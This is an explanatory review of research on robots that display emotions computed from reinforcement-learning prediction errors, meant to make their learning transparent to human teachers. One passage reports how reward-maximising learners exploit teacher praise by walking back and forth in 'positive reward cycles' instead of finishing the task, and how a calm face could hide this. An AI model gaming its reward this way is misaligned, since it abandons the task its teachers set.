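# Emotional Expressions of Learning Robots and Agents as a Way to Make Their Learning Transparent

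## Learning by reward and the proposal to show it as emotion

A learning robot with emotional expressions works out its behaviour by trial and error and, as it learns, shows people joy, distress, hope, fear or a similar state. Software computes this state from the same numbers that drive the learning, and the robot expresses it through its face, posture, lights, sounds or spoken phrases. This is meant to help people who train the robot, or who live or work near it, follow how the learning is going and judge when to step in. Software agents without a body, such as virtual characters, can use the same technique.

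Research on emotion in machines that learn from reward goes back to the late 1990s. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) identified 52 papers on it. Most of this research has used emotion as an additional influence on what agents learn or choose, with the aim of helping them adapt better. *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions* (Broekens and Chetouani, 2021) argues for the narrower idea of using emotion to help people understand a robot's learning.

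### How a robot learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each step the robot is in a state, such as its position in a room and what it is carrying. It picks an action, ends up in a new state and receives a reward, which can be positive, negative or zero. Nobody tells it which action would have been right. It has to find a policy (a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state) that brings in as much reward as possible over the long run. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, so a reward that arrives two steps later is multiplied by γ².

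Many learners do this by estimating values. The value Q(s, a) is the learner's current estimate of the discounted future reward from taking action a in state s. Broekens and Chetouani give the example of a ten-by-ten maze in which the exit gives a reward of 5 and the discount factor γ is 0.7. A learner that has mastered this maze gives the last move a value of 5, the move before it 3.5 and the one before that 2.45. The values rise towards the exit, so the robot can reach it by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

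At the start the values are guesses, and each step corrects one of them. Q-learning, a standard method, does it with this rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · TD

TD = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ open to the robot there. The first two terms of TD make up a new estimate of what the action was worth, informed by one more step of experience. Subtracting the old estimate leaves the prediction error, which specialists call the temporal-difference or TD error. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. A positive error means that the step turned out better than the learner had estimated, a negative one that it turned out worse. A close relative of Q-learning, SARSA, replaces the best next action with the one the robot really takes next, good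 or bad:

TD = r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The difference between Q-learning and SARSA matters when a robot shows its prediction errors as facial expressions. In the maze example, suppose all values start at zero, the learning rate is 0.5, and the robot walks the same route twice. On the first run, the last move has a prediction error of 5, and its value rises to 2.5. On the second run, the next-to-last move earns no reward but leads to a square where a move worth 2.5 is available, so its error is 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75. A person watching would see nothing special happen there. By the end of the second run, the next-to-last move has a value of 0.875 and the last move 3.75. On the third run, the robot makes the next-to-last move but then tries an unfamiliar turn with a value of zero instead of going to the exit. Under Q-learning, the error for the next-to-last move is 0.7 × 3.75 − 0.875 = 1.75,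 so the robot would smile. Under SARSA, it is 0.7 × 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, so the robot would frown.

That unfamiliar turn is an example of exploration, which means trying actions other than the best known so far in order to learn about them. Designers build it in because a robot that always took the action with the highest value so far would never find out about the rest. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, describe two common methods. An ε-greedy learner takes the best-valued action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. A softmax learner can choose any action but is more likely to choose those with higher values. On a task that stays the same, prediction errors shrink as the values settle, which is called convergence. The robot's behaviour may stop changing well before its values do.

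Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE have no prediction error, because they adjust the policy directly from the rewards of a whole run and keep no values. Actor-critic methods keep values and use the prediction error both to correct them and to make the action just taken more or less likely in future. Learners that plan with a model of their surroundings usually compute no explicit error, but Broekens and Chetouani point out that subtracting the old value from the new one gives the same quantity. Their proposal therefore covers many learning robots, but not all.

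### People as teachers

Unlike an observer, a teacher takes part in the learning, and Najar and Chetouani classify the ways to do so. In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task. Guidance concerns future actions, for instance by narrowing the choice from ten drawers to two. Feedback concerns past actions, and can be a simple evaluation (a button for good or bad, a number between −1 and 1) or a correction that names the better action. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, add the ranking of several attempts and report that all these methods have drawbacks. A demonstration is concrete, but the teacher must be able to do the task. A correction requires the teacher to identify the error accurately. Evaluations are easy to give, but they are seldom specific enough and vary with how closely the teacher is paying attention. Rankings fail when all the attempts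 are about equally bad, as with two uncomfortable gaits of a powered exoskeleton.

The simplest way to use a teacher's verdict is to add it as a number to the reward from the task, R′ = R + Rʰ, where Rʰ is the human part. The learner then treats praise like any other reward, so its effect spreads back to earlier moves, just as the 5 at the exit did. Other designs use the verdict as the value of the one action it judges, which amounts to setting γ to zero, or apply it to the policy. Guidance can also influence only the current choice of action.

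A teacher's misjudgement can end up in what the robot learns by any of these routes. Engineers are still working on this problem with real robots. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses how people correct robot arms during learning. They step in when progress stalls, and their corrections are often not the best available. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports training on five tasks, including inserting a memory module and folding a towel, with 57% fewer human interventions than an earlier method, HIL-SERL, and an average success rate 8.6% higher. Human attention is limited, and people give it according to what they believe about the robot's progress. Baraka and colleagues define the field as requiring that what the robot does or communicates influence the human's input.

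### What behaviour leaves open

A robot at a junction might turn left even though the right turn leads to its charging station. It may be exploring while its values favour the right turn, or it may be following a bad model whose values favour the left. The movement looks the same in both cases. Broekens and Chetouani argue that the exploring robot needs no help, because it has already learned that the right turn is better, whereas the robot with the bad model needs correcting. They conclude that reinforcement learning lacks transparency because this difference is "not observable".

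A single wrong move doesn't show whether a robot is exploring or has learned the wrong values, but a long series of moves can. With two turns to choose from and ε at 0.1, an ε-greedy robot whose values rank the turns correctly takes the wrong one about once in twenty visits, while a robot whose values rank them the wrong way round takes it about nineteen times. But people seldom get to watch twenty visits to the same junction, and the robot's values would change in the meantime. Exploration is also not always a rare wrong move, since a robot programmed to seek out what is new may spend many minutes on things that lead nowhere useful.

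People say they would respond to such behaviour either by stepping in or by holding back. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of a simulated cleaning robot and a simulated robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning. After each video they asked how the participants would help, collecting 204 answers in all. One participant remarked that a robot seemed to wander aimlessly until it stumbled into dirt. The researchers classed this remark as "Consistent Failure", a pattern that in their analysis calls for telling the robot its goal or demonstrating part of the task. Other participants would have left the robot alone, which the researchers treat as a deliberate teaching strategy that lets the robot explore. The participants could not act on the robot, so the answers show what they intended to do but not what effect it would have had.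 People teaching a robot at home may likewise step in and interrupt exploration it would have learned from, or hold back while it repeats a mistake.

### The robot in the bedroom

Broekens and Chetouani published their proposal online in 2019 and in print in 2021. They start from small children, who also learn by trial and error in front of others. A child's expression shows a parent, without language, how an attempt is going. If a robot's expressions were tied to its learning in the same way, its owner might be able to read them without training.

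Linking emotions to the learning process is the hard part. Moerland and colleagues found that designers derive emotions in learning agents from four sources: needs modelled on those of a body (hunger produces distress), an appraisal of the situation (an unexpected change produces surprise), the reward and the values, or fixed wiring (bumping into a wall produces frustration). Broekens and Chetouani choose reward and values because these require only what a value-based learner already computes, such as prediction errors, which are available even in a robot without hunger or a bumper.

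Broekens and Chetouani base the step from error to emotion on the theory that Broekens set out in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018), or TDRL theory. According to this theory, emotions are manifestations of prediction errors. Joy and distress correspond to errors at the present step, and hope and fear to errors that the learner anticipates. Broekens and Chetouani support the theory mostly by analogy, arguing that emotions and prediction errors both arise from an evaluation of what is happening, change what the individual does next, and serve its long-term welfare. These similarities do not prove that emotions are manifestations of prediction errors, but the proposal for robots does not depend on that claim. It needs only an informative number and a facial expression that people can read, and Broekens and Chetouani themselves warn against taking the emotion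 words literally.

They make their case with a story that they tell three times. You have unpacked a new household robot, which is learning its way around and how to fetch things. It seems to wander at random in your bedroom. You think it is lost and lead it back to the living room, but it returns to the bedroom and keeps wandering. The dealer explains by phone that it is exploring and that this is normal. You still don't know how long this will last, or whether the robot will really be lost the next time.

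Now the same robot expresses emotions. It looks joyful as it moves about the bedroom, so you suppose it is learning something. When you lead it away, it shows distress and then, as you persist, fear. When you let go, it goes back and looks happy again. Later, when you ask for a drink, it shows hope and leaves the room, so you conclude that it was never lost.

The last version of the story describes what the robot computes. The robot starts in a curiosity mode, in which reducing its uncertainty about the surroundings is rewarding. It has already covered the living room, but the bedroom is new, so prediction errors there are positive and the robot shows joy. When you interfere, its uncertainty falls less than it had estimated, so the errors become negative and it shows distress. If you keep pushing, it predicts negative errors and shows fear. The request for a drink switches the robot to task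 mode. It estimates about a 50 percent chance of a very high reward and shows this anticipated positive error as hope.

Much of this illustration's appeal comes from the curiosity reward. If the robot were rewarded only for delivering drinks, it could explore the same bedroom with prediction errors close to zero and a blank face. A robot that had settled into a poor routine and correctly predicted its poor results would also have errors close to zero. Prediction errors compare an outcome with the learner's own estimate, so they do not show whether a move was exploratory, which is what the owner could not see. The owner's final conclusion also rests at least as much on the robot setting off for the drink as on its hopeful look.

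### Signal, display and understanding

The word "emotion" can refer to two things in such a robot. The emotion signal is the number or category that the software computes and that its designers name after an emotion. The display is what people see or hear. Broekens and Chetouani make the same distinction when they remark that robot expression and "robot feeling" may be different things. They mention unpublished work in which Broekens deliberately made the display differ from the signal by rescaling the prediction errors before showing them on a simple face, so that the size of the reward no longer affected the strength of the expression.

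A display is faithful if it varies with the internal quantity that its designers mean it to express. An engineer can check this from a log file, without testing the display on people. Transparency is the degree to which people can tell what the robot is doing, why, and how its learning is going, so even a perfectly faithful display does not add to transparency if nobody can read it.

Each person who deals with a learning robot forms a mental model of it, a working idea of what the robot knows, wants and does when it learns. The person understands the robot to the extent that this model matches the actual robot. Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, describe the problem as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. In their terms, watching the robot work narrows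 the gap implicitly, while a signal designed for the purpose narrows it explicitly. An emotional display is one such signal. Someone who understands the robot should be able to predict what it will do next, and this ability is stronger evidence of understanding than the person's feeling that they understand.

Finally, trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on the robot and how reliable it is. More trust can make calibration worse, for example if people rely on a robot because it has a charming face, even though it still drops half the glasses it handles.

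### Five premises

The case for emotional displays then comes down to five premises. Broekens and Chetouani do not number them, but their conclusion needs them all.

1. Learning is opaque: from behaviour alone, people cannot tell well enough how a robot's learning stands.
2. Designers can compute an emotion signal from the learning process itself.
3. People can read the display that expresses this signal.
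4. Reading it improves their understanding of the robot and, if they teach it, their teaching.
5. The display does not mislead them about the robot.

The paper is a position paper with no experiment on people, so its support for the three premises is uneven. It develops the second in most detail, with formulas and references to earlier simulations. The argument about exploration supports the first and is sound, but it does not show how badly people do in practice. The third relies on research into human faces, and only a test can settle whether those results carry over to a robot's face driven by prediction errors.

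The evidence Broekens and Chetouani cite that comes closest to supporting the fourth premise is an experiment in which a robot assistant made a mistake and tried to correct it. People preferred an expressive version of the robot to a more efficient silent one. But people can prefer a robot without understanding it, and their preference for the less efficient one should worry anyone who holds the fifth premise. Broekens and Chetouani are also unsure whether joy and distress are the right labels, how expressions should be timed, and what users will expect of a robot that looks afraid. They ask for benchmark scenarios and for work that will "confirm or disconfirm" the idea.

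Failure would matter more for some items in the list than for others. If people misread a face, a designer can try another face, a light, or a sentence. But the display is unnecessary if people already follow a robot's learning well enough by watching it.

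## What people infer from watching a robot learn

Researchers have mostly judged what people understand of a robot's learning from how they teach it. But teaching changes what the robot does next, so this method mixes what people observe with the effects of their own teaching. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) removed the teaching by showing people videos of machines learning by trial and error and asking them what was happening.

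### How well people follow progress

The researchers first interviewed nine people, five of them students who knew something about reinforcement learning. The participants watched a small animated figure learn to cross a frozen lake without falling in, and said aloud what they thought was happening. Four themes accounted for 127 of their 264 statements: the learner's goals, knowledge, decision-making and way of learning. The figure showed no emotions, and participants' remarks about feelings were too rare to form a theme, even though one question asked what was going on in the learner's "brain".

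The participants in the main study were the 34 people who had proposed ways of teaching a simulated cleaning robot and a simulated robot arm. The cleaning robot used Q-learning to learn to clear two patches of dirt and leave the room without breaking any vases. The arm used an actor-critic method to learn to push a box of medication across a table. After each of six clips, participants estimated in percent how much of the task the robot had learned, then answered an open question on each of the four themes. This produced 816 answers, which the researchers divided into 1,105 statements.

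Participants' estimates suggest that people can notice a robot's learning. On average, the estimates rose steadily from the early clips to the late ones and closely followed the robots' actual progress, measured by the reward collected. Participants put the cleaning robot ahead early on and the arm ahead later, which also matched the actual learning curves.

Following a robot's learning at home would be harder, though. Participants had read an introduction to reinforcement learning and knew what earned each robot its reward. They also saw a kind of time-lapse. The researchers saved the cleaning robot's policy every 500 runs, and 94 seconds of video covered all 10,000 training runs. An owner would see one run after another, with hardly any difference between them.

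In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) found that people judged a learner's current ability more accurately than its improvement. Participants trained a virtual dog to follow a path into a house without entering the garden. In one experiment, the dog improved over several game days according to a fixed script, whatever the participants did. Their ratings of its current ability correlated with its true ability at 0.95, but their ratings of its improvement since the day before correlated with the true improvement at only 0.44. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may need to see more actions to judge a change than to judge a level. None of the 37 participants noticed that their rewards and punishments had no effect, and all rated their own training above the middle of the scale.

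### What people think is going on inside

The answers about the cleaning robot and the arm show what people believed lay behind the behaviour.

| Theme | What participants inferred (number of statements) |
|---|---|
| Goals | achieving the task (276), doing it well (55), learning about the surroundings (13), no goal (4) |
| Knowledge | of the surroundings (89), of what counts as success (86), of how to do the task (78), too little knowledge (43) |
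| Decision making | from expected outcomes (90), from past experience (65), undirected or by trial and error (49), no decisions (28) |
| Learning mechanisms | from feedback (81), by exploring (59), by reasoning (27), no learning (12) |

Much of this is right or nearly right, since a Q-learner's choices do depend on past experience and expected outcomes. The statements about reasoning are less accurate. For example, one participant thought the robot had split the room into four quadrants, but this kind of Q-learner has no map to split. Participants also rated all four themes as relevant at every stage, and the ratings tended to rise from early to late learning. People seem to find it more fitting to describe the robot in terms of goals and knowledge once its behaviour looks orderly.

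The thirteen statements about learning the surroundings matter most for the robot in the bedroom. Participants nearly always assumed the robot was trying to do its task. An owner who assumes the same will think a robot exploring out of curiosity is failing to fetch a drink.

In about 8% of the statements, people denied that the robot had goals or enough knowledge, or that it was making decisions or learning. Some of these statements were surely correct, since a robot knows almost nothing at the start of training. All the counts are approximate because Hilpert and colleagues did not check whether a second person would sort the statements the same way.

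### Three ways of misreading a learner

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined these answers and the 204 teaching proposals for misunderstandings that could harm teaching. They describe three patterns.

- **Exploration looks like randomness or a failure to learn.** One participant wrote that the robot "is not learning here at all", another that it seemed to decide randomly.
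- **Gradual improvement goes unnoticed, and people expect learning to be faster than it is.** One participant saw the robot gain knowledge over three attempts and then concluded from an error that the knowledge had vanished. Another put a success down to "an accidental movement".
- **The robot seems to have its priorities wrong.** One participant decided that avoiding furniture was its main goal, and that it got stuck for this reason.

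The paper calls these patterns frequent but gives no counts, and only twelve statements in the original analysis denied outright that the robot was learning. Observers who call the robot's moves random are sometimes right, because an ε-greedy learner does explore at random, but they are wrong to conclude from a random move that the robot is learning nothing.

People make this mistake because a robot can learn a good deal before its behaviour changes. Suppose a robot at a junction usually turns left, which it values at 1.4. The right turn is worth 2, but the robot initially values it at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each try of the right turn closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so its value rises to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.54. It overtakes the left turn only after the twelfth try, when it reaches 1.44. Until then, someone watching sees the robot occasionally turn right, then go back to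 turning left. It looks as if the robot keeps forgetting the better turn, although it learns from every try.

Conversely, values sometimes keep changing after the behaviour has settled. People in these studies followed progress well, but the studies measured progress by the reward collected, which is a measure of behaviour.

### How a misreading reaches the robot

Someone who only watches a robot can misjudge it without doing any harm, but a teacher acts on the mistake. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert and colleagues found that people decide whether to step in by asking themselves whether the behaviour is a pattern or a one-off, whether it is good compared with the robot's earlier attempts or only good enough for the task, and whether it is what they want. The answers depend on how the teacher interprets the behaviour.

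Some of the proposals in that study would not have helped the robots. One participant wanted the robot "to be programmed to learn from its mistakes", which it was already doing. Others wanted to give the cleaning robot a map or tell it where the vases stood, but its Q-learning could not use this information. One person decided to leave the robot alone because they had run out of ideas, rather than to let it explore: "I have reached the end of my wisdom".

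Teachers can also misjudge how a robot uses their praise. Suppose a dog's owner rewards each step towards the house with 0.5 and punishes each step back with 0.2. A learner that takes the reward as a message ("that was right") will learn the route. A learner that maximises reward can earn more by walking back and forth, since each round trip earns a net 0.3 and going inside would end the task. Ho and colleagues call this a positive reward cycle. In their first experiment, 36 of 39 people gave feedback that contained at least one such cycle, even when the researchers used the participants' own judgements of how a dog would trade off treats against scoldings.

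Ho and colleagues then ran three experiments, with 180 participants each, in which people trained learners that actually responded to their feedback. People could teach the whole route to learners that treated feedback as a message. They could get the reward-maximising learners to stay on the path, but often not to enter the house. The better a learner was at maximising reward, the worse it tended to do at the task. Simulated teachers that rewarded only the final step into the house succeeded with every kind of learner, so the task itself was not the obstacle. Participants, however, kept using rewards for the earlier steps to communicate, and did not cut those rewards more when the learner was exploiting them.

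The participants were thinking of dogs and, in one experiment, of a four-year-old boy, so they might treat a robot differently. But the habit seems strong. Sarin, Ho and colleagues report in *Punishment* that people expect a punishment that conveys a message but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that leaves the offender worse off. This can be a problem for a robot that adds its teacher's evaluations to its reward, because it can fall into positive reward cycles.

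People also change what they reward as the learner changes. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that a teacher's feedback on an action depends partly on the learner's current policy. Many training algorithms had assumed that it depends only on the behaviour the teacher wants. For example, a dog that usually tramples the flowers may earn a treat for walking around them, but get nothing once it does so regularly. Participants in the dog experiments likewise gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the dog improved.

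MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH for such feedback and used it to teach several behaviours to a wheeled robot. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), Shah, Halpern and colleagues later found that COACH can perform poorly under three kinds of feedback that people might plausibly give, and proved that a modified version converges under all three.

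But a better algorithm does not help a teacher who misunderstands the robot's current policy. If the teacher mistakes one exploratory wrong turn for a habit, they will see the next correct turn as a big improvement and praise it heavily, although the robot would almost always have made it anyway. MacGlashan and colleagues suggested studying how people's beliefs about a learner's policy differ from the actual policy.

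### Measuring the mismatch

Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, tried to put a number on the gap between a teacher's mental model and the learner. They had 150 people teach a virtual robot the rules of a puzzle like sudoku, with coloured shapes instead of digits. In each of up to 25 rounds, a participant showed the robot three pieces and typed in a few words what they meant to teach. The robot learned only from the pieces. Three blue ones taught it "blue", and three different shapes taught it that shapes must differ. A language model matched the typed intention to the concepts the robot could learn, which gave a mismatch score for the round:

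S = 1 − (learned concepts that the teacher intended) / (all concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, S was 1. The formula ignores anything the teacher intended to teach but failed to get across. It gives a perfect 0 to someone who means to teach shapes and colours but teaches only colours, although Richter and colleagues give the score for this case as 0.5.

One group of 50 received feedback based on the mismatch score. A second group heard only whether the last round had taught the robot anything, and a third received neither. Their average teaching scores were 81%, 73% and 68% of the maximum. The first group's lead over the second only just reached significance on a one-sided test, but its lead over the third was much clearer (p = .003).

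The group that taught best did not feel that they understood the robot. When asked whether they had a correct mental model of how it learned, they averaged 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below both other groups. Richter and colleagues suggest that the feedback this group received helped because it seldom rewarded success that came by luck. People can learn from such feedback to avoid a bad method without learning why it is bad. The robot learned each concept in a single round, so the result does not apply to exploration or slow convergence, which viewers of the cleaning robot misunderstood.

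### The gap that a display would have to fill

The first premise holds, but in a narrower form than Broekens and Chetouani need for their argument. People can see how well a robot performs, so a face that brightened as performance rose would add little. They are much worse at judging how fast it is improving, and they cannot see values that change before or after the behaviour does. A useful display would show this hidden change, for which *Grounding Insight* proposes a signal, and would also show whether a wrong move is an experiment or the robot's best guess. None of these researchers asked people to tell experiments from best guesses, so the claim that people can't still rests on the argument about the junction.

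Teachers may need to know more than that the robot has just learned something. The second group in the puzzle experiment had this information after every round, but did not teach significantly better than the group without it. The first group seems to have benefited from finding out whether the robot had learned what they meant to teach.

An emotional display probably wouldn't correct the misunderstanding about praise, and might make it worse. A robot that looks joyful when praised seems to have understood the praise. If it then learns to walk in circles for more praise, its prediction errors will shrink as the praise becomes predictable, and its face will become as calm as that of a robot that has mastered the task. A sentence in the manual about how the robot uses praise might help more.

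## Joy, distress, hope and fear computed from prediction errors

A display can show changes in a robot's values only if its designers take the signal from inside the learner. Broekens and Chetouani take it from the prediction errors. Other researchers have used the same emotion words for very different quantities, so one robot may smile because its battery is full and another because it has just revised a value upwards.

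### Four sources of an emotion signal

In the survey by Moerland and colleagues, robots with needs like those of a body keep track of variables such as their energy level, each with a set point. A robot's well-being W falls as the variables move away from their set points:

W = K − Σ θᵢ · |hᵢ* − hᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the current level of a variable, hᵢ* its set point, θᵢ its weight and K a constant. In some designs the robot counts as happy when W rises and as unhappy when W falls.

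Other designers borrow from appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which emotions result from judging what an event means for oneself, such as whether it is new, whether it helps or hinders one's goals, and whether one can control it. Some of these judgements are easy to turn into numbers. A robot can compute how outdated its knowledge of a place is by counting the steps since its last visit. Others are harder to quantify, and researchers have defined them in incompatible ways. One team measured control by the number of earlier visits to a state, another by the ratio of successes to failures, and a third by the absence of obstacles.

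Hard-wired emotions skip all this. In some designs, a camera detects a smile on someone's face and the robot becomes happy too.

The remaining designers, among them Broekens and Chetouani, use only rewards and values, which a value-based learner already has. The same formula therefore works for a robot that fetches drinks and one that sorts parcels, without new decisions about what either robot "needs". This advantage is smaller for hope and fear than for joy and distress, because the later definition of hope and fear also requires a model of the surroundings and a program that plans with it, both of which a plain Q-learner lacks.

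### Joy and distress

Broekens and Chetouani define joy and distress by the sign of the prediction error:

Joy = TD, if TD > 0

Distress = TD, if TD < 0

The size of the error gives the intensity, and an error of zero produces neither emotion. This excludes neutral surprise, so the robot shows nothing when an unexpected event makes its prospects neither better nor worse.

The definition grew out of a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Jacobs (2013), in *Mapping Elements of Reinforcement Learning to Human Emotions*. A year later, Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014), in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, published a formula with an additional factor:

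J = (r + V(s′) − V(s)) · (1 − P)

V(s) is the value of a state, and P is the probability that the action leads from s to s′. The factor 1 − P makes unexpected events more intense, in line with psychological theories of joy. But if a robot's moves never fail, P is always 1 and J is always zero, so the robot would show no distress even when an expected reward did not arrive.

In *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Moerland, Broekens and Jonker dropped the factor. They started from psychologist Rainer Reisenzein's theory that the intensity of an emotion is the product of belief (how likely a state of affairs is, from 0 to 1) and desire (how good or bad it would be). Something that has just happened is certain, so belief is 1 and the intensity equals desire. They measured desire by the prediction error, which gives the simple definition above.

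### Joy on the way to a missing reward

A small example shows how joy and distress develop as a robot learns. Three cells lie in a row. The robot always walks from the first to the third and receives a reward of 1 on leaving the third, which ends the run. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor 0.9, and all values start at zero. After three runs, someone removes the reward.

| Run | Error on leaving cell 1 | Error on leaving cell 2 | Error on leaving cell 3 |
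|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 4 (no reward) | 0.304 | 0.338 | −0.875 |
| 5 (no reward) | 0.304 | −0.225 | −0.438 |
| 6 (no reward) | 0.051 | −0.309 | −0.219 |
| 7 (no reward) | −0.114 | −0.253 | −0.109 |

On the first run, the reward is unexpected and the error is 1. Half of this error is added to the value of cell 3, which rises to 0.5. On the second run, the move from cell 2 to cell 3 therefore produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, although this step earns no reward. At the end of that run, the reward exceeds the estimate by only 0.5. On the third run, joy also appears at the first step, while joy at the exit falls to 0.25, a quarter of its strength on the first run, even though the reward is the same.

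On the fourth run the reward is gone, but the robot still shows joy at two steps on its way to the exit. The display is accurate, because the values of the first two cells are still rising as the robot learns from the rewards of earlier runs. On the fifth run the robot has already found the exit empty once, yet it leaves cell 1 with the same joy as before. The missing reward has lowered the value of cell 3, but this drop has not yet spread to the earlier cells. The first step does not produce distress until the seventh run.

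The signal therefore reflects the learner's estimates, which can be out of date. An observer who knows that the reward is gone can tell from the robot's joy that it hasn't learned this yet, but other observers will probably take the joy to mean that something good is coming.

The pattern also depends on the learning algorithm. A robot that plans with a model can use the first reward to update all the cells at once, giving them values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. On the second run all its errors are zero, so it shows no joy. The two robots would show different emotions while walking the same route for the same reward. Even among Q-learners, joy at the exit would fade by a tenth per run with a learning rate of 0.1 and by half with a rate of 0.5. An owner who has learned to interpret one robot's expressions could therefore misinterpret another's.

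### Hope and fear as the value of a state

Joy and distress concern what has just happened, whereas hope and fear concern what may come. Values are estimates of future reward, so Jacobs and colleagues used the value of the current state for both:

HF(s) = V(s)

A positive value counts as hope and a negative one as fear. *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear* (2015), by Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker, developed this model further. The model needs no planning, and its results in the corridor look natural. At the start of the fourth run, hope is about 0.10 in cell 1, 0.45 in cell 2 and 0.875 in cell 3, so the robot looks more hopeful the closer it gets to the exit.

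Broekens himself later rejected the idea in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, pointing out that values settle at a fixed level. If the reward in the corridor had remained, the robot would have stayed hopeful about something it was sure to get, whereas people do not hope for what they take for granted or fear what they are fully used to.

Moerland and colleagues raised a different objection, which is that a value is an average over possible futures. If a state leads to a reward of 1 or a penalty of 1 with equal probability, its value is zero, so the robot shows neither hope nor fear, even though both would be appropriate.

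A third problem is that the zero point of rewards is arbitrary. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 10. A robot whose value of −5 counted as fear now has a value of +5, which counts as hope, but it chooses the same actions because their ranking has not changed. Prediction errors stay the same because the added amounts cancel out.

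### Hope and fear as errors found by looking ahead

In the newer definition, fear is anticipated distress and hope is anticipated joy. Broekens gives the example of his six-year-old son looking into a ravine while the boy's mother holds him. The boy isn't afraid, because he doesn't imagine falling, but his mother does imagine it and holds him tighter. By analogy, a robot can have fear only if it can run through possible futures, which requires a model of what its actions lead to.

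Moerland and colleagues wrote this down as follows. For each state s′ that the robot might reach within a limited number of steps, the program multiplies a belief by a desire:

Hope = the largest positive b(s′) · d(s′)

Fear = the most negative b(s′) · d(s′)

For a path of n steps from the current state s₀ to s′:

b = Π π(sₜ, aₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

d = Σ γᵗ · rₜ + γⁿ · V(s′) − V(s₀)

Belief b is the probability that the robot follows a given path. To compute it, the program multiplies together, for every step, the probability π that the robot chooses the action and the probability P that the action has the given result. Desire d is the prediction error for the whole path, which is the rewards along the way plus the discounted value of the final state, minus the value of the present state. If several paths lead to the same state, the program adds up their products of belief and desire. Hope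 and fear each refer to the single future event with the largest such product.

Suppose a robot has learned that it delivers a drink successfully half the time. Success brings a reward of 1 and failure a reward of 0, so the value of its present state is 0.5 if discounting is ignored. Success would produce a prediction error of +0.5, which gives a hope of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and failure would produce an error of −0.5, which gives an equally strong fear. When a value is correct, the possible errors, weighted by their probabilities, add up to zero, so hope and fear are always equally strong if there are only two possible outcomes. The robot in the bedroom story also put its chances at about 50 percent, but its owner saw only hope. The formula gives that result only if the robot's value has not yet been updated to reflect the request for a drink. Otherwise the designers must decide what the face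 should show when both signals are equally strong.

#### The cliff

Moerland and colleagues tested fear on a simulated walk along a cliff. The agent receives a reward of 0.02 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling off the edge and −0.001 for every other step. The row of cells along the edge is slippery, and an agent that steps on it has a 0.01 probability of slipping in each of the four directions. The best route therefore runs one row further from the edge than the shortest one.

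The program cannot check every possible future, so it samples some of them with UCT, a search method that focuses on promising or little-explored paths. With 100 sampled paths of up to four steps, the agent detected the cliff at every distance from one to four cells. With paths of only two steps, or with only 15 paths, it sometimes missed the cliff from three or four cells away.

Broekens later compared this result with rumination in people, who become more afraid the more they imagine what could go wrong. The result also implies that an owner cannot be sure a robot is safe when it shows no fear near a staircase, because the robot may not have looked far enough ahead.

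Fear also depended on how the agent chose its actions, even when the cliff was equally deadly. An ε-greedy agent's fear rose steeply right beside the cliff, because one of its random moves could take it over the edge. A softmax agent practically never steps off, because that action has such a low value, but it might well step onto the slippery row. It was therefore more afraid than the ε-greedy agent at a distance, and its fear rose less sharply near the edge.

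The fear signal also depended on the size of the rewards. In early versions, when an agent was some way from the cliff, its fear signal was stronger for taking a step back than for falling, although its search had found the cliff. A step back was only slightly bad but quite likely, and the designers had not made the penalty for falling large enough to outweigh its low probability. They eventually made it a thousand times the penalty for a step, a ratio they still call debatable. Engineers who choose rewards only to obtain good behaviour may never notice such a problem, because an agent can avoid the cliff well even when its fear signal responds to something trivial.

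#### The taxi and Pac-Man

The same researchers studied hope with a simulated taxi that picks up a passenger and takes them to a fixed destination. Attempts to drop the passenger off succeed 70% of the time. A success gives a reward of 1, a failure −0.1 and every other step −0.01. The agent first completed the task at around step 400, but it showed no hope on its next trips because no attempt had failed yet and it treated success as certain. An attempt first failed at around step 500, and from then on the agent showed hope each time it approached the destination.

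The taxi started to look hopeful only after its first failure, which follows from the definition but would puzzle a passenger. It also showed no hope in the two corners from which completing the trip takes eight steps, because it searched only seven steps ahead.

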